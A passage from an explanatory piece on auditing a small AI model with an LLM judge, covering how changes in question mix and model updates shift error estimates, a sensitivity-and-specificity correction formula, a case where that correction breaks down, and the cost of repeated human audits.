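The error rate found in an audit applies to the model and the mix of questions sampled. Suppose the small model is wrong on 2% of refund questions and 15% of customs questions. If 5% of questions are about customs, its overall error rate is 2.7%. If the shop starts selling abroad and that share rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 5.9%, although the model hasn't changed. The shop can predict this if it has measured the error rate for each kind of question and knows the new mix, but the prediction may still be poor. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, the worst prediction made from separate rates was off by 9.9 points on average.

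Updating the model causes a harder problem, because the judge's bias changes with the model's accuracy. In the example with 200 labels, the judge overestimated accuracy by six points. If the small model improves to 95% accuracy and the judge passes right and wrong replies at the same rates as before, the judge will pass 94.9% of all replies. Subtracting the old six points would give an estimate of 88.9%, which would hide most of the improvement.

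Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that avoids this:

estimated accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes (160 of 164 in the example), and specificity is its catch rate (20 of 36). With the new pass rate of 94.9%, the formula correctly gives 95% as the share of right answers. The formula still works when that share changes, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

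A judge's error rates often differ between the models it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the formula that corrects for the judge's errors, with the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the formula divided by a number close to zero for that model, which turned small mistakes in the error rates into enormous ones in the result. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

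The shop needs fresh human labels after each update to its small model. A new version may differ less from the old one than Gemma does from Qwen, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the judge will probably miss a larger share of errors as the model improves. If the shop replaces the judge instead, it can test the new one on replies that people have already labelled, as long as nobody used those labels to tune it.

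Each update also invalidates the evidence for leaving a model unchecked. At ten minutes per audit, 352 clean audits take nearly 59 hours, which is a lot for a model that changes every week and impossible for one that changes every five hours. The shop could update less often, or it could keep checking the replies where an error would be expensive and stop checking only those where a few dozen clean audits are enough evidence.
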